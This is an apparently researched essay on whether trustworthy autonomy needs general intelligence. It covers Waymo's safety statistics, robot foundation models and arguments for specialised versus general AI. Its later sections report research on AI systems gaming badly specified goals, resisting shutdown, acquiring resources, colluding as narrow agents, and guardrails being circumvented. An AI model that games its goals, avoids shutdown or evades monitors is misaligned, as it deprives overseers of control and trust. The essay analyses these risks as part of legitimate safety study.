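Deaths are so rare, even with human drivers, that measuring their rate takes an enormous number of miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were safer than human drivers. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

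Suppose that the cars' true rate is *r* deaths per mile and that deaths happen independently of each other. The probability of driving *N* miles without a death is then e^(−*rN*). The test requires this probability to be at most 5 per cent for cars that are only as safe as human drivers, so *rN* must be at least −ln 0.05, or about 3. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *N* comes to about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over that distance.

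Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly this number, but they aren't enough, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths and two of the three fatal crashes happened in places and on dates that Waymo's figures cover. With two deaths, the same test needs about 580 million miles, and with three about 710 million.

These deaths are included, although Waymo did not cause them, because the human figure of 1.09 also includes people who died through no fault of the driver they collided with. Nobody has a reliable count of those people, so they can't be subtracted. The human figure also covers rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has hardly driven, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo's record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

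The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers on surface streets in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, while Waymo's cars were involved in two. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. The result is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. Waymo does not claim a lower death rate and says it has not driven far enough to test for one.

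The calculation also assumes that the cars stayed the same. Waymo has changed its software many times, although more than 80 per cent of its miles date from 2025 or later. A new release could be worse than the old ones, and it would have to drive several hundred million miles before anyone could tell from the number of deaths. Waymo therefore tests each release beforehand and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether its approval process works.

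Sifakis demands a failure rate of no more than one in 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks. Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is about one death in 3 million hours. That is about 30 times his limit, so a driverless car could be much safer than human drivers and still not meet his standard.

### Koopman and other critics

According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies' pages of aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents.

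Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check them, and the insurers' researchers obtained a similar result. This answers any suspicion that the company is hiding injuries. But the crash rate still leaves out mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus, driving between the cones of a construction zone or blocking an ambulance.

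Waymo's comparison also leaves out some harm to people, because it includes only crashes in which something touches its car. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, according to Understanding AI, a car swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. This crash would not count even if it had happened on a city street. The rule treats human drivers the same way, since police records don't list untouched vehicles in their crashes either. But it matters more for driverless cars if they are more likely than people to stop in odd places. In the crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always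 being too cautious.

Other critics think average human driving is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, many of them in old cars. Infobae reports the argument that the comparison therefore mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which any new car can have. This seems wrong. According to Waymo, emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent only about an eighth of the total. Waymo also cites a study done with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars overall.

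The point about drunk and distracted drivers is harder to answer. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both standards legitimate, and add that a car isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do. Which standard matters depends partly on whom the car replaces. The average driver is too strict a benchmark if the passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, but too lenient if they would have ridden with a careful taxi driver.

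Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. A human-driven car always has an occupant, but 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo. Six of those 31 crashes caused an actual or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with someone on board. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, the reduction would have been about 74 per cent instead of 81.

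Waymo replies that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, and that crashes that set off airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is inside, are also down by 82 per cent. But empty cars add traffic. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. If every mile a person would have driven becomes two Waymo miles, one of them empty, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to 64 per cent. This is still a large gain, and human taxi drivers also drive empty miles.

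### Tesla's missing mileage

Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service in Austin, but there is no comparable record for it. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS says that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Without mileage, nobody can calculate how often a company's cars crash per mile, and the number of crashes alone can mislead. For example, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, mostly because it had put many more cars on the road.

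If Tesla publishes its mileage, researchers will also have to adjust for when its cars drive. In early October 2026 the company began running its cars in Austin until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said they would not run later yet because Tesla was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a fleet that stops at 11 p.m. should have a better record than one that runs until morning, even if it drives no better.

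### Is narrow design the reason?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that driving safely on open streets doesn't require general intelligence, at least on the streets where its cars operate. The cars must have met many situations that nobody planned for, yet they have injured people far less often than human drivers do.

A defender of general intelligence could reply that Waymo's cars rely on it, because human staff assist them remotely. Waymo says this assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. But remote help is too slow to prevent a crash at an intersection, so the car brakes on its own when someone runs a red light. The assistants probably contribute more by getting cars out of confusing situations before they become dangerous, and by keeping the service running. Waymo has not published a comparison with cars that lack this help, so how much it lowers the crash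 rate is unknown.

It is much harder to say how far the record is due to the cars' narrowness. They never drink, text or fall asleep, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit, but a driverless car with general intelligence might have these advantages too. Waymo's cars also carry more sensors than ordinary ones. They drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Part of their software was trained using a broad model. The comparison with human drivers measures the combined effect of all this, and there is no generally intelligent car to compare them with.

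Cruise's record shows that specialised software and remote help do not guarantee a good result. Teoh and colleagues judged that its driverless cars had been, or might have been, the main contributor to 9 of their 41 reportable crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo's. The numbers are too small to rank the two companies, and the study had no mileage for Cruise. But Cruise's cars worked in some of the same cities as Waymo's, and Cruise lost its permits because of how its car handled a single crash.

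The record is also limited to places that suit the cars. After California's ban in November, Waymo said it was suspending all freeway driving, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, so it will take longer to collect the data needed for a freeway comparison. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in cities that Waymo enters later. None of the five areas in Waymo's figures gets much snow, which can hide lane markings and lengthen stopping distances, so the crash record does not yet show how well the cars would cope with it.

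## What broadly trained models add to a system built for one job

Waymo used Gemini, a model that can also write poems and explain tax law, to train part of its driving software, but its cars only drive. Many developers of robots and office software now similarly start with a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, and adapt it to one job. Whether the result counts as narrow AI depends on whether we judge it by its training data, its abilities, or what its owner lets it do.

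### Breadth of training, skill and authority

Suppose a hospital uses a large language model to sort patients' letters into five trays. The model's training is broad, because it learned from much of the internet. Its skill, the range of tasks it can do well, is also broad, since it could answer the letters in a dozen languages. But its authority, the range of things it is allowed to do, is very narrow, because the hospital's computer accepts only a number from one to five.

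| System | Training | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light detector | Pictures of traffic lights | One task | Reports a colour to the planner |
| Waymo's vision-language model | Text and images of all kinds, then driving | Interpreting unusual road scenes | Informs the software that generates trajectories |
| Hospital letter sorter | Much of the internet | Most office work that involves text | Selects one of five trays |
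| Household robot with a general model | Web data and records from many robots | Many chores | Moves its arms in someone's home |

Authority is the easiest of the three to limit, because ordinary software outside the model can enforce the limit. Sifakis gives the example of a broker authorized to execute transactions within predefined limits, and such limits work no matter how much the broker knows. Skill is harder to limit. Developers can fine-tune a model, training it further on examples of one job, but they can't easily find out what else it can still do afterwards. Telling the model only to sort letters is an even weaker limit, because it works only if the model follows the instruction.

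Those who believe trustworthy autonomy does not require general intelligence could therefore be right that a system's authority can be narrow, but wrong that its training can be. A car might need very broad training to interpret a strange scene, even if it is only authorized to drive.

### From a camera image to a motor command

Vision-language-action models show how broad training can reach a machine's motors. They take camera images and a written instruction, and produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It controls robot arms that fold laundry, make espresso and peel vegetables. If its task is to peel vegetables and its next step is to pick up the peeler, it works roughly as follows:

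1. An encoder converts the images from up to four cameras into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the network can process. The written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints become tokens as well.
2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, processes all the tokens together. Because it has already learned from text and images on many subjects, it can connect the word "peeler" with the right object on the counter.
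3. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses the result to generate the next 50 target positions for the arms. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so this covers one second of movement.
4. A simple conventional controller drives the motors towards each target position. After 15 or 25 of them, the robot switches to a new plan based on more recent images.

The action expert begins with random numbers and corrects them in five rounds. If *A*ₙ is the planned movement after *n* rounds, then

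*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *v*(*A*ₙ, *n*, *s*)/5,

where *s* stands for the scene and the instruction, and *v* is the correction that the network has learned to calculate. *A*₀ is pure noise and *A*₅ is the finished movement.

The random start helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would reach straight into the cup. With a random start, the network can reach around one side or the other. Google's RT-2, an earlier model from 2023, instead divided each part of a movement into 256 steps and produced the step numbers the way it produced words.

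### A slow planner and a fast controller

Ai and colleagues pair this controller with two slower models. One breaks a task such as cleaning the kitchen into steps and selects the next one. The other generates pictures of how the scene should look at the end of that step, for example with the fridge door open and the gripper on its handle. It makes new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. The arms keep moving while the slower models run, because the controller uses the latest step and pictures available. It may send 200 commands between one set of pictures and the next.

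Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also separates planning from movement. A reasoning model plans the task and gives instructions in ordinary language, and a vision-language-action model carries them out.

A kitchen robot can usually work with a four-second-old picture because the fridge doesn't move. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres in four seconds, so a model that slow can't help it react when a child runs into the road. Broad knowledge can improve that reaction only if training has already built the knowledge into the car's fast controller.

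### Does broad training improve a single skill?

Robots have much less data to learn from than language models do, so researchers first tried to pool it. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project combined more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. Its results suggested that a robot could benefit from data from other kinds of robot, but each laboratory had its own equipment and tests, which made careful comparison difficult.

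In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) ran a much stricter test at the Toyota Research Institute, comparing three versions of the same control network. The first learned a single task from scratch. The second learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which covered more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and included some of the Open X-Embodiment data. The third had the same broad training, then fine-tuning on a single task.

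The team ran about 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots, with 50 for each version of the network on each task under each set of conditions. The versions ran in random order from matching starting positions, and the people who scored them did not know which one they were watching. For two simple tasks that were part of the broad training, the success rates were:

| Task | Demonstrations of the task | One task only | Broad training only | Broad training and fine-tuning |
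|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | 49 | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Turn a mug the right way up | 490 | 84% | 56% | 88% |

The fine-tuned network did far better than the single-task network with the kiwi, where there were few demonstrations to learn from. With the mug, it had only two more successes in 50 attempts, which could easily be luck. The network with broad training alone did worst on both tasks, so broad training was most useful here as a starting point for fine-tuning on a specific task.

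The results were similar for five longer jobs that the broad training had not included, such as slicing an apple, cleaning a litter box and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. After fine-tuning, the broadly trained network completed significantly more of the steps than the single-task network in four of the five. In one job, the robot had to open a cabinet and put a bowl, drinks, fruit, toast and cereal on a breakfast tray. The single-task network never finished this job, although it had learned from 229 demonstrations. The broadly trained network finished it on some attempts, and still did better when fine-tuned on only 15 per cent of the demonstrations, about 34.

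Broad training helped more when conditions changed. Under ordinary conditions in simulation, the fine-tuned network was clearly better than the single-task one on 3 of 16 tasks. When Barreiros and colleagues changed the lighting, surfaces and camera positions, it was clearly better on 10. This is some evidence that broad training helps with situations the designers did not foresee. But these changes were mild compared with finding a child left in a parked car, and most success rates still fell.

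After the tests, the team also found that it had scaled some of the training data incorrectly, but it did not repeat the expensive real-world trials. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the mistake made little difference under ordinary conditions but lowered the broadly trained network's performance under changed ones. The comparison also covered only one training run of each network, and another run might have performed somewhat better or worse.

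Smaller experiments are much less reliable. If two networks both succeed half the time, luck alone will produce a gap of at least 20 percentage points in about one comparison in 20 when each network gets 50 trials. With ten trials each, a gap of at least 50 points will appear about as often. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

### Can one model replace several specialists?

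At the Toyota institute, a broadly trained network still needed fine-tuning to perform best. Physical Intelligence has tried to build a single model that does many jobs without this step. The company tested an earlier model, *π0.5* (2025), in mock homes and in three real homes that the model had not encountered in training. Ai and colleagues then tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, where it had to follow three to six instructions in a row for tasks such as tidying objects and wiping up spills. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6.

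They also compared π0.7 with specialist models that Physical Intelligence had introduced in November 2025 for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. The company had made each specialist by fine-tuning a general model on one task, using rewards for success. Because the specialists also had broad training, the comparison tests whether a model loses skill at one job when it has to do many. π0.7 roughly matched the specialists at all three jobs, and it built more boxes and folded more laundry per hour.

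However, the training data for π0.7 included recordings of the specialists at work, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. When Ai and colleagues left out the recordings of earlier models' attempts, the new model did worse on all of these tasks. A general model may therefore replace specialists in use, but developers may still need them to produce its training data. The results come from the company that makes the models, so an independent test would be more convincing.

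Results from simulation are mixed. *HandsOn* (2026) tested eight multi-task models on 50 tasks for robot hands, with 100 attempts at each. The best model succeeded in 29.1 per cent of attempts, compared with about 10 per cent for separate single-task models. The comparison is rough because the single-task models' goals had been set in an earlier way on 38 of the tasks. *DexJoCo* (2026) used 11 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. π0.5 had the highest success rate, but a much smaller model trained from scratch did about as well.

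*GroundingPI* (2026) applies a model trained to locate things in images to both driving and robot arms. But no company seems to have published a blind trial on real roads that compares otherwise identical cars with and without broad training.

The machines failed far too often for dangerous work in all the experiments above that have published rates. Even the fine-tuned network dropped, missed or misplaced the kiwi in 9 of 50 attempts. Broad training can greatly improve a skill and still leave it millions of times less reliable than Sifakis's limit requires for safety-critical tasks.

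### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AI should specialise and that even human intelligence is not general. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the tasks they can't do. For example, a computer program can easily beat even Magnus Carlsen, who plays chess better than other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data.

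Their main argument is that resources are limited. A model that learns unrelated tasks must divide its capacity among them, and learning one can interfere with another. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and owes its success to a design made for that task. They conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be handled by separate AI systems.

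The theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to. It averages over every conceivable problem, and most of these have no pattern, but practical tasks have a lot in common. Setting a breakfast tray and clearing a kitchen counter both require a robot to find objects, grasp them and avoid knocking others over, and the Toyota experiments suggest that training on some tasks helps with others. π0.7 also folded more laundry per hour than the company's specialist laundry model, though no one tested it on an unrelated problem such as protein folding.

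Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general model might match specialists if it develops specialised parts internally. Some large models already send each input to only some of their parts. But allowing for this makes the claim hard to test, because any general model that equals a specialist could count as internally specialised. Still, specialisation helps in some of the experiments. In *HandsOn*, using the best of the eight models for each task would have raised the average success rate from 29.1 to 35.4 per cent. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the best models were picked after the tests.

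An AI agent calls a language model many times during a job, often for something simple, such as choosing a program to run or putting an address into the right format. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that a huge general model is an expensive way to do this. They propose that developers record an agent's requests, sort them into recurring types and fine-tune a small model for each type.

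*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends small models for most of an agent's work and large ones for the hardest cases. It counts safety-critical judgements that require nuanced understanding among the hardest cases, and these matter most for trust. The system must also recognise which cases are hard. If an agent receives 10,000 requests a day, 200 of them hard, and passes 95 per cent of the hard ones to the large model, the other ten will go to a small model that can't handle them. Training the small models further on routine requests would not reduce that number.

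### Sutton's bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress slows, and a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power eventually overtakes these programs. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat those with more human chess knowledge. Programs that learned from data later overtook hand-built systems for recognising speech and images.

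Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but distinguish a developer's knowledge of a field from a system's concentration on it. As computers improve, developers may need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but the system may still work best if it does nothing else. DeepMind's AlphaZero fits both views, because it used one general learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game.

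Sutton's argument is therefore no reason to think that a driverless car needs general intelligence. It is a stronger objection to the explicit decision-making models that Sifakis and Harel recommend, because learned methods might overtake those models as they have overtaken hand-built systems elsewhere. Sifakis calls the hope that reasoning will emerge from larger models a technically unfounded gamble, and says that it conveniently justifies technology companies' enormous investments. The companies do have a commercial interest, but that doesn't show that the method fails, and language models have already gained many abilities as they got larger.

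Sutton's examples concern performance, not proof of safety. Failing one time in a thousand would be excellent for a chess program but unacceptable for a car. Even if a learned planner drives better than a hand-written one, engineers may still want a small hand-written monitor that they can verify. The evidence so far best supports training a model broadly for perception and skilled movement, then fine-tuning it for the job and firmly limiting what it is allowed to do. There is much weaker evidence for having one general model do many jobs at once.

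### Testing without a list of possible answers

A traffic-light detector has four possible outputs: red, amber, green and no light. It can therefore make 12 kinds of mistake, such as reporting green when the light is red. Testers can't try every possible picture, but they can decide how dangerous each kind of mistake is and count how often it happens.

A broad component has no such list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, somebody could give a robot 10⁴⁰ different ten-word strings as instructions. The Toyota network produces 320 numbers at a time to describe a movement, so even if each number had only ten possible values, there would be 10³²⁰ possible outputs. Most of these instructions and movements would be nonsense, but testers can't write down in advance which movements would be right for every sensible instruction in every room, or what kinds of mistake to look for.

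Broad training can also create new kinds of failure. In the simulated version of the kiwi task, the single-task network often missed the kiwi but always attempted the right job, whereas the broadly trained networks sometimes moved a different object or did not move at all. In another simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the single-task network succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned one 33.5 per cent. The fine-tuned network never moved in almost half its attempts. The team linked such delays to training recordings in which the arms stayed still at the beginning. An average score would have hidden this failure, because the fine-tuned network did better than the single-task one on average.

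Testers also have to consider how people word their requests. π0.7 learned from poor performances as well as good ones, and its instructions normally include a request for the highest quality and no mistakes. Testers who use only those settings learn little about what the robot would do if a software fault changed them. Ai and colleagues also tried instructions that contradicted the training data, asking robots to put the rubbish in the bin for dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin. π0.7 did this much better than earlier models, which tended to sort the items the usual way. Such a habit could be dangerous if the unusual instruction were to leave something alone.

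Engineers can still test a random sample of situations. If a component passes 30,000 such tests without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 times. But this applies only to the mix of situations sampled, and a new kitchen or new ways of phrasing requests may change that mix. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it hopeless to test an unlimited range of skills one by one, and would instead measure how quickly a system learns new ones. That may be a good measure of research progress, but operators need to predict how the machine will behave.

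The more practical solution is to limit what the broad component can output. Mobileye's vision-language model, for example, can only advise the planner. On the Toyota robots, conventional software between the network and the arms handles collision avoidance. The hospital's letter sorter can make only 20 kinds of mistake, because a letter that belongs in one of the five trays can go into any of the other four. But a short list of outputs prevents the model from using some of what it has learned. If a patient describes symptoms of a stroke and none of the trays is for emergencies, the model may identify the danger but have no way to report it.

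## Whether general intelligence makes a system easier or harder to trust

The hospital could add a tray for emergencies, but somebody would have to anticipate every other kind of letter that needs its own tray. It could instead let the model decide what each letter needs and then ring patients, book appointments or call an ambulance. The model would need fewer rules, but its mistakes could do far more harm. Researchers disagree about whether its broad understanding is a reason to trust it more or less with such powers.

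### Fewer rules and fewer absurd mistakes

People leave most things out of their instructions. A nurse who asks a porter to take a blood sample to the laboratory as fast as possible does not tell him not to knock patients over or wedge open a fire door. A narrow delivery robot needs a rule against each of these, and every new rule may conflict with the old ones. A robot that understood what the nurse wanted could work out most of the rules itself, including some that nobody had thought to write.

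A generally intelligent robot could recognise an absurd instruction. If a software fault told it to deliver the same sample 400 times, it would ask what had gone wrong, while a narrow robot would keep following the instruction.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much harm a simple function can do when it cannot detect bad data. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

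On 29 October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, and this happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after a similar false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

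MCAS did one job and used no machine learning, so a narrow design doesn't by itself make a system safe. But fixing it didn't require general intelligence. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The crashes are a better reason to limit a narrow function's authority than to give machines general intelligence.

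General understanding might also make a system easier to test. Sifakis observes that a rational agent would be much simpler to validate, because it would treat logically equivalent situations alike, and if it passed a hard test, it would also pass easier ones of the same kind. Suppose testers want to check that a car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and each of ten positions in other lanes may or may not contain a vehicle. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the scene. If the car is rational and the other vehicles stay in their lanes, testers need to try only one version.

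According to simulations that Sifakis cites, current driving systems are not rational in this sense, and a car that handles a complex junction may fail at a simpler one. He blames the systems' lack of understanding and common sense. If he is right, broader understanding should help, but broadly trained models are not reliably consistent either. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the same model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one.

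### Unpredictable scope and badly chosen goals

A system can understand what people want and still not do it, just as a successful swindler can. People who think general intelligence makes a system harder to trust therefore ask how it will use that understanding.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in 2025 that the main difference between narrow and general systems is what people can predict about them. People can't predict every move of a top chess program, or they could beat it, but they know it will only play chess. They may not be able to predict even what kind of thing a general system will do. Aguirre is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Keep the Future Human, the website presenting his essay, says nobody should build such systems until people can guarantee the systems are secure.

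Aguirre would make the developers of these systems strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, so he would leave it under the existing rules for cars. A highly capable system that only answers questions would also face lighter rules. But he concedes that these categories are hard to keep apart, because improving a system in one of the three respects tends to improve it in the others. He also notes that driving is a narrow task only in name, since a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough.

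*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on goals. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that a system can satisfy their words but not their intention. Or they may specify it well and still train a system that has learned a different goal. Suppose trainers reward a delivery robot whenever a camera above a desk records a parcel. The robot may learn to put parcels on desks or to put them in front of cameras. These goals lead to the same behaviour in every test until somebody moves a camera.

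Bengio and colleagues expect greater capability to make such loopholes more dangerous. If one plan in a million earns a high score by exploiting a loophole, a system that considers 1,000 plans has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while a system that considers ten million will almost certainly find several. They also argue that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it succeed.

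A taxi's planner may find loopholes too, but only in how it steers and brakes. It might learn to creep over stop lines, which can still kill someone, but it can't influence the people who inspect it. This limit is a considerable advantage of narrow systems.

### Many bounded services instead of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, proposed a way to get the abilities of a general system without building a general agent. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services". Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, explains that each service does a specific task and is bounded in its results, its resources and the time it takes. For example, a translation service might become better than any human translator and still only translate.

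In the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI research and development is a collection of tasks, and that AI can automate more and more of them, including those involved in improving AI. Eventually people could ask for a service that does almost any job, and an automated development process would build it. The whole system would be general because it could always produce another service, even if each service were narrow. In a talk transcribed in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler described agents as useful products of such a system but not central to it.

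A hospital could order a system that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, test it against a rival product and replace it if it did badly. Drexler thinks broad knowledge is compatible with a strict focus on one task, so the checker might know a great deal of medicine. A later restatement, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the idea to large language models and describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

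Drexler accepts that AI services would reduce the problems of controlling general AI without solving them, and that they could empower bad actors or help people build dangerous agents. He also wants more research on how to prevent a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

His proposal suits work that people can plan in advance. It is less helpful to a car that encounters something new at 50 kilometres an hour, because the car has no time to request a new service. Developers can add one afterwards, much as Waymo retrains its driving software, but the first car to encounter the problem has to rely on the services it already has.

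### A general system that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no agency. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goals of its own and ways to act on the world. The Scientist AI could be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only estimate probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

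The system would weigh every theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is, rather than settle on the most likely one. Each extra bit needed to state a theory would halve its weight. Suppose a warehouse robot wants to push aside a bundle of cloth. The theory that the bundle is laundry takes three bits fewer to state than the theory that somebody is asleep under a blanket, so its starting weight is eight times as large (2³). Then the bundle moves slightly, which is four times as likely if there is a person inside. The ratio falls to two to one, so the probability of a person is one in three. If pushing a sleeping person would cause injury 30 per cent of the time, the risk of injury from pushing the bundle is 10 per cent.

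A network that chose the likelier theory would classify the bundle as laundry and estimate zero risk. The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail and block the push if the hospital or warehouse had set a risk limit of, say, 1 per cent. It would then guard against hazards that depend on meaning, roughly as a safety monitor guards against unsafe distances and speeds.

Runtime assurance works because the monitor is much simpler than the controller it watches, so engineers can verify it. Bengio and colleagues, however, say that their guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. In practice the guardrail would be a large neural network that only approximates the correct probabilities, and researchers have so far tried the methods only on small theories in particular fields. The 10 per cent in the example is also only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it.

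The system also might not remain passive, because a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and would have a second copy of the Scientist AI block dangerous questions and answers.

Driving a car or running a power grid requires acting, so a system that only answers questions could advise or check the machine doing the job but not replace it. On such jobs, Bengio and colleagues are fairly close to the defenders of narrow AI. They write that narrow agents, such as driving systems, might be safe to operate if their capabilities are limited enough, but warn that several narrow agents could collude.

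### Will people choose the safer design?

The essayist Gwern argued in 2016 that AI tools that only inform people will lose to agents that act, because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. An agent may also learn faster, because it can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which other programs to use.

A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a plastic melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need the results of about 2,000 past experiments at random temperatures, on average, to narrow the range that far. A system that runs its own experiments can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time, halving it, and so needs only ten experiments.

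This is a serious objection to tools with no initiative. But the method in the example takes a few lines of code, and a program that uses it can control a furnace without being able to do anything else. Narrow agents could therefore have much of the advantage Gwern describes. Bengio and colleagues also expect their system's predictions could help people design good experiments without an agent.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Drexler on different grounds, arguing that integrated agents may outperform collections of services. A company's decision to hire an engineer, for example, depends on next year's products, the bank balance and rumours about competitors. Separate services for recruitment, finance and strategy would have to pass this information to each other, and each would have to identify what might be relevant to the others. A single agent would already have the information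 in one place.

Dividing work among agents has improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. Both objections concern performance more than trust. If Gwern and Ngo are right, companies will be tempted to use general agents even where narrow systems are safer. But customers and regulators can refuse those agents, just as airlines cannot use an uncertified autopilot even if it saves fuel.

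### Could narrow agents become general together?

Drexler's proposal assumes that people will know whether they are building a general system. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think that one might emerge without anybody having designed it. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

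In their example, one agent divides up the work of writing a financial report, and others find the company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends. Together, the agents can write a report that none could write alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because specialised agents are often cheaper than the most powerful model, and because standard protocols let agents find each other and exchange work. Growth could be slow while companies reorganise around the technology, or sudden if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks. People might do some of the narrow jobs, such as manual work, while the agents set the objectives.

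Examining one model couldn't reveal this kind of general intelligence, so Tomašev and colleagues would monitor whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. The range is important because nearly every machine, including a bicycle, can do something that its parts can't, and that alone doesn't make it generally intelligent.

The paper does not identify any network that has reached this point, and present agent teams are unreliable, which suggests that it may be some way off. The hypothesis still shows a gap in the argument for narrow parts, because proving that each part is narrow does not prove that the whole is. The gap matters little for a driverless car, which has a fixed set of parts and can only drive. It matters more for an office agent that can hire other agents over the internet, because nobody can list in advance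 what the group will be able to do.

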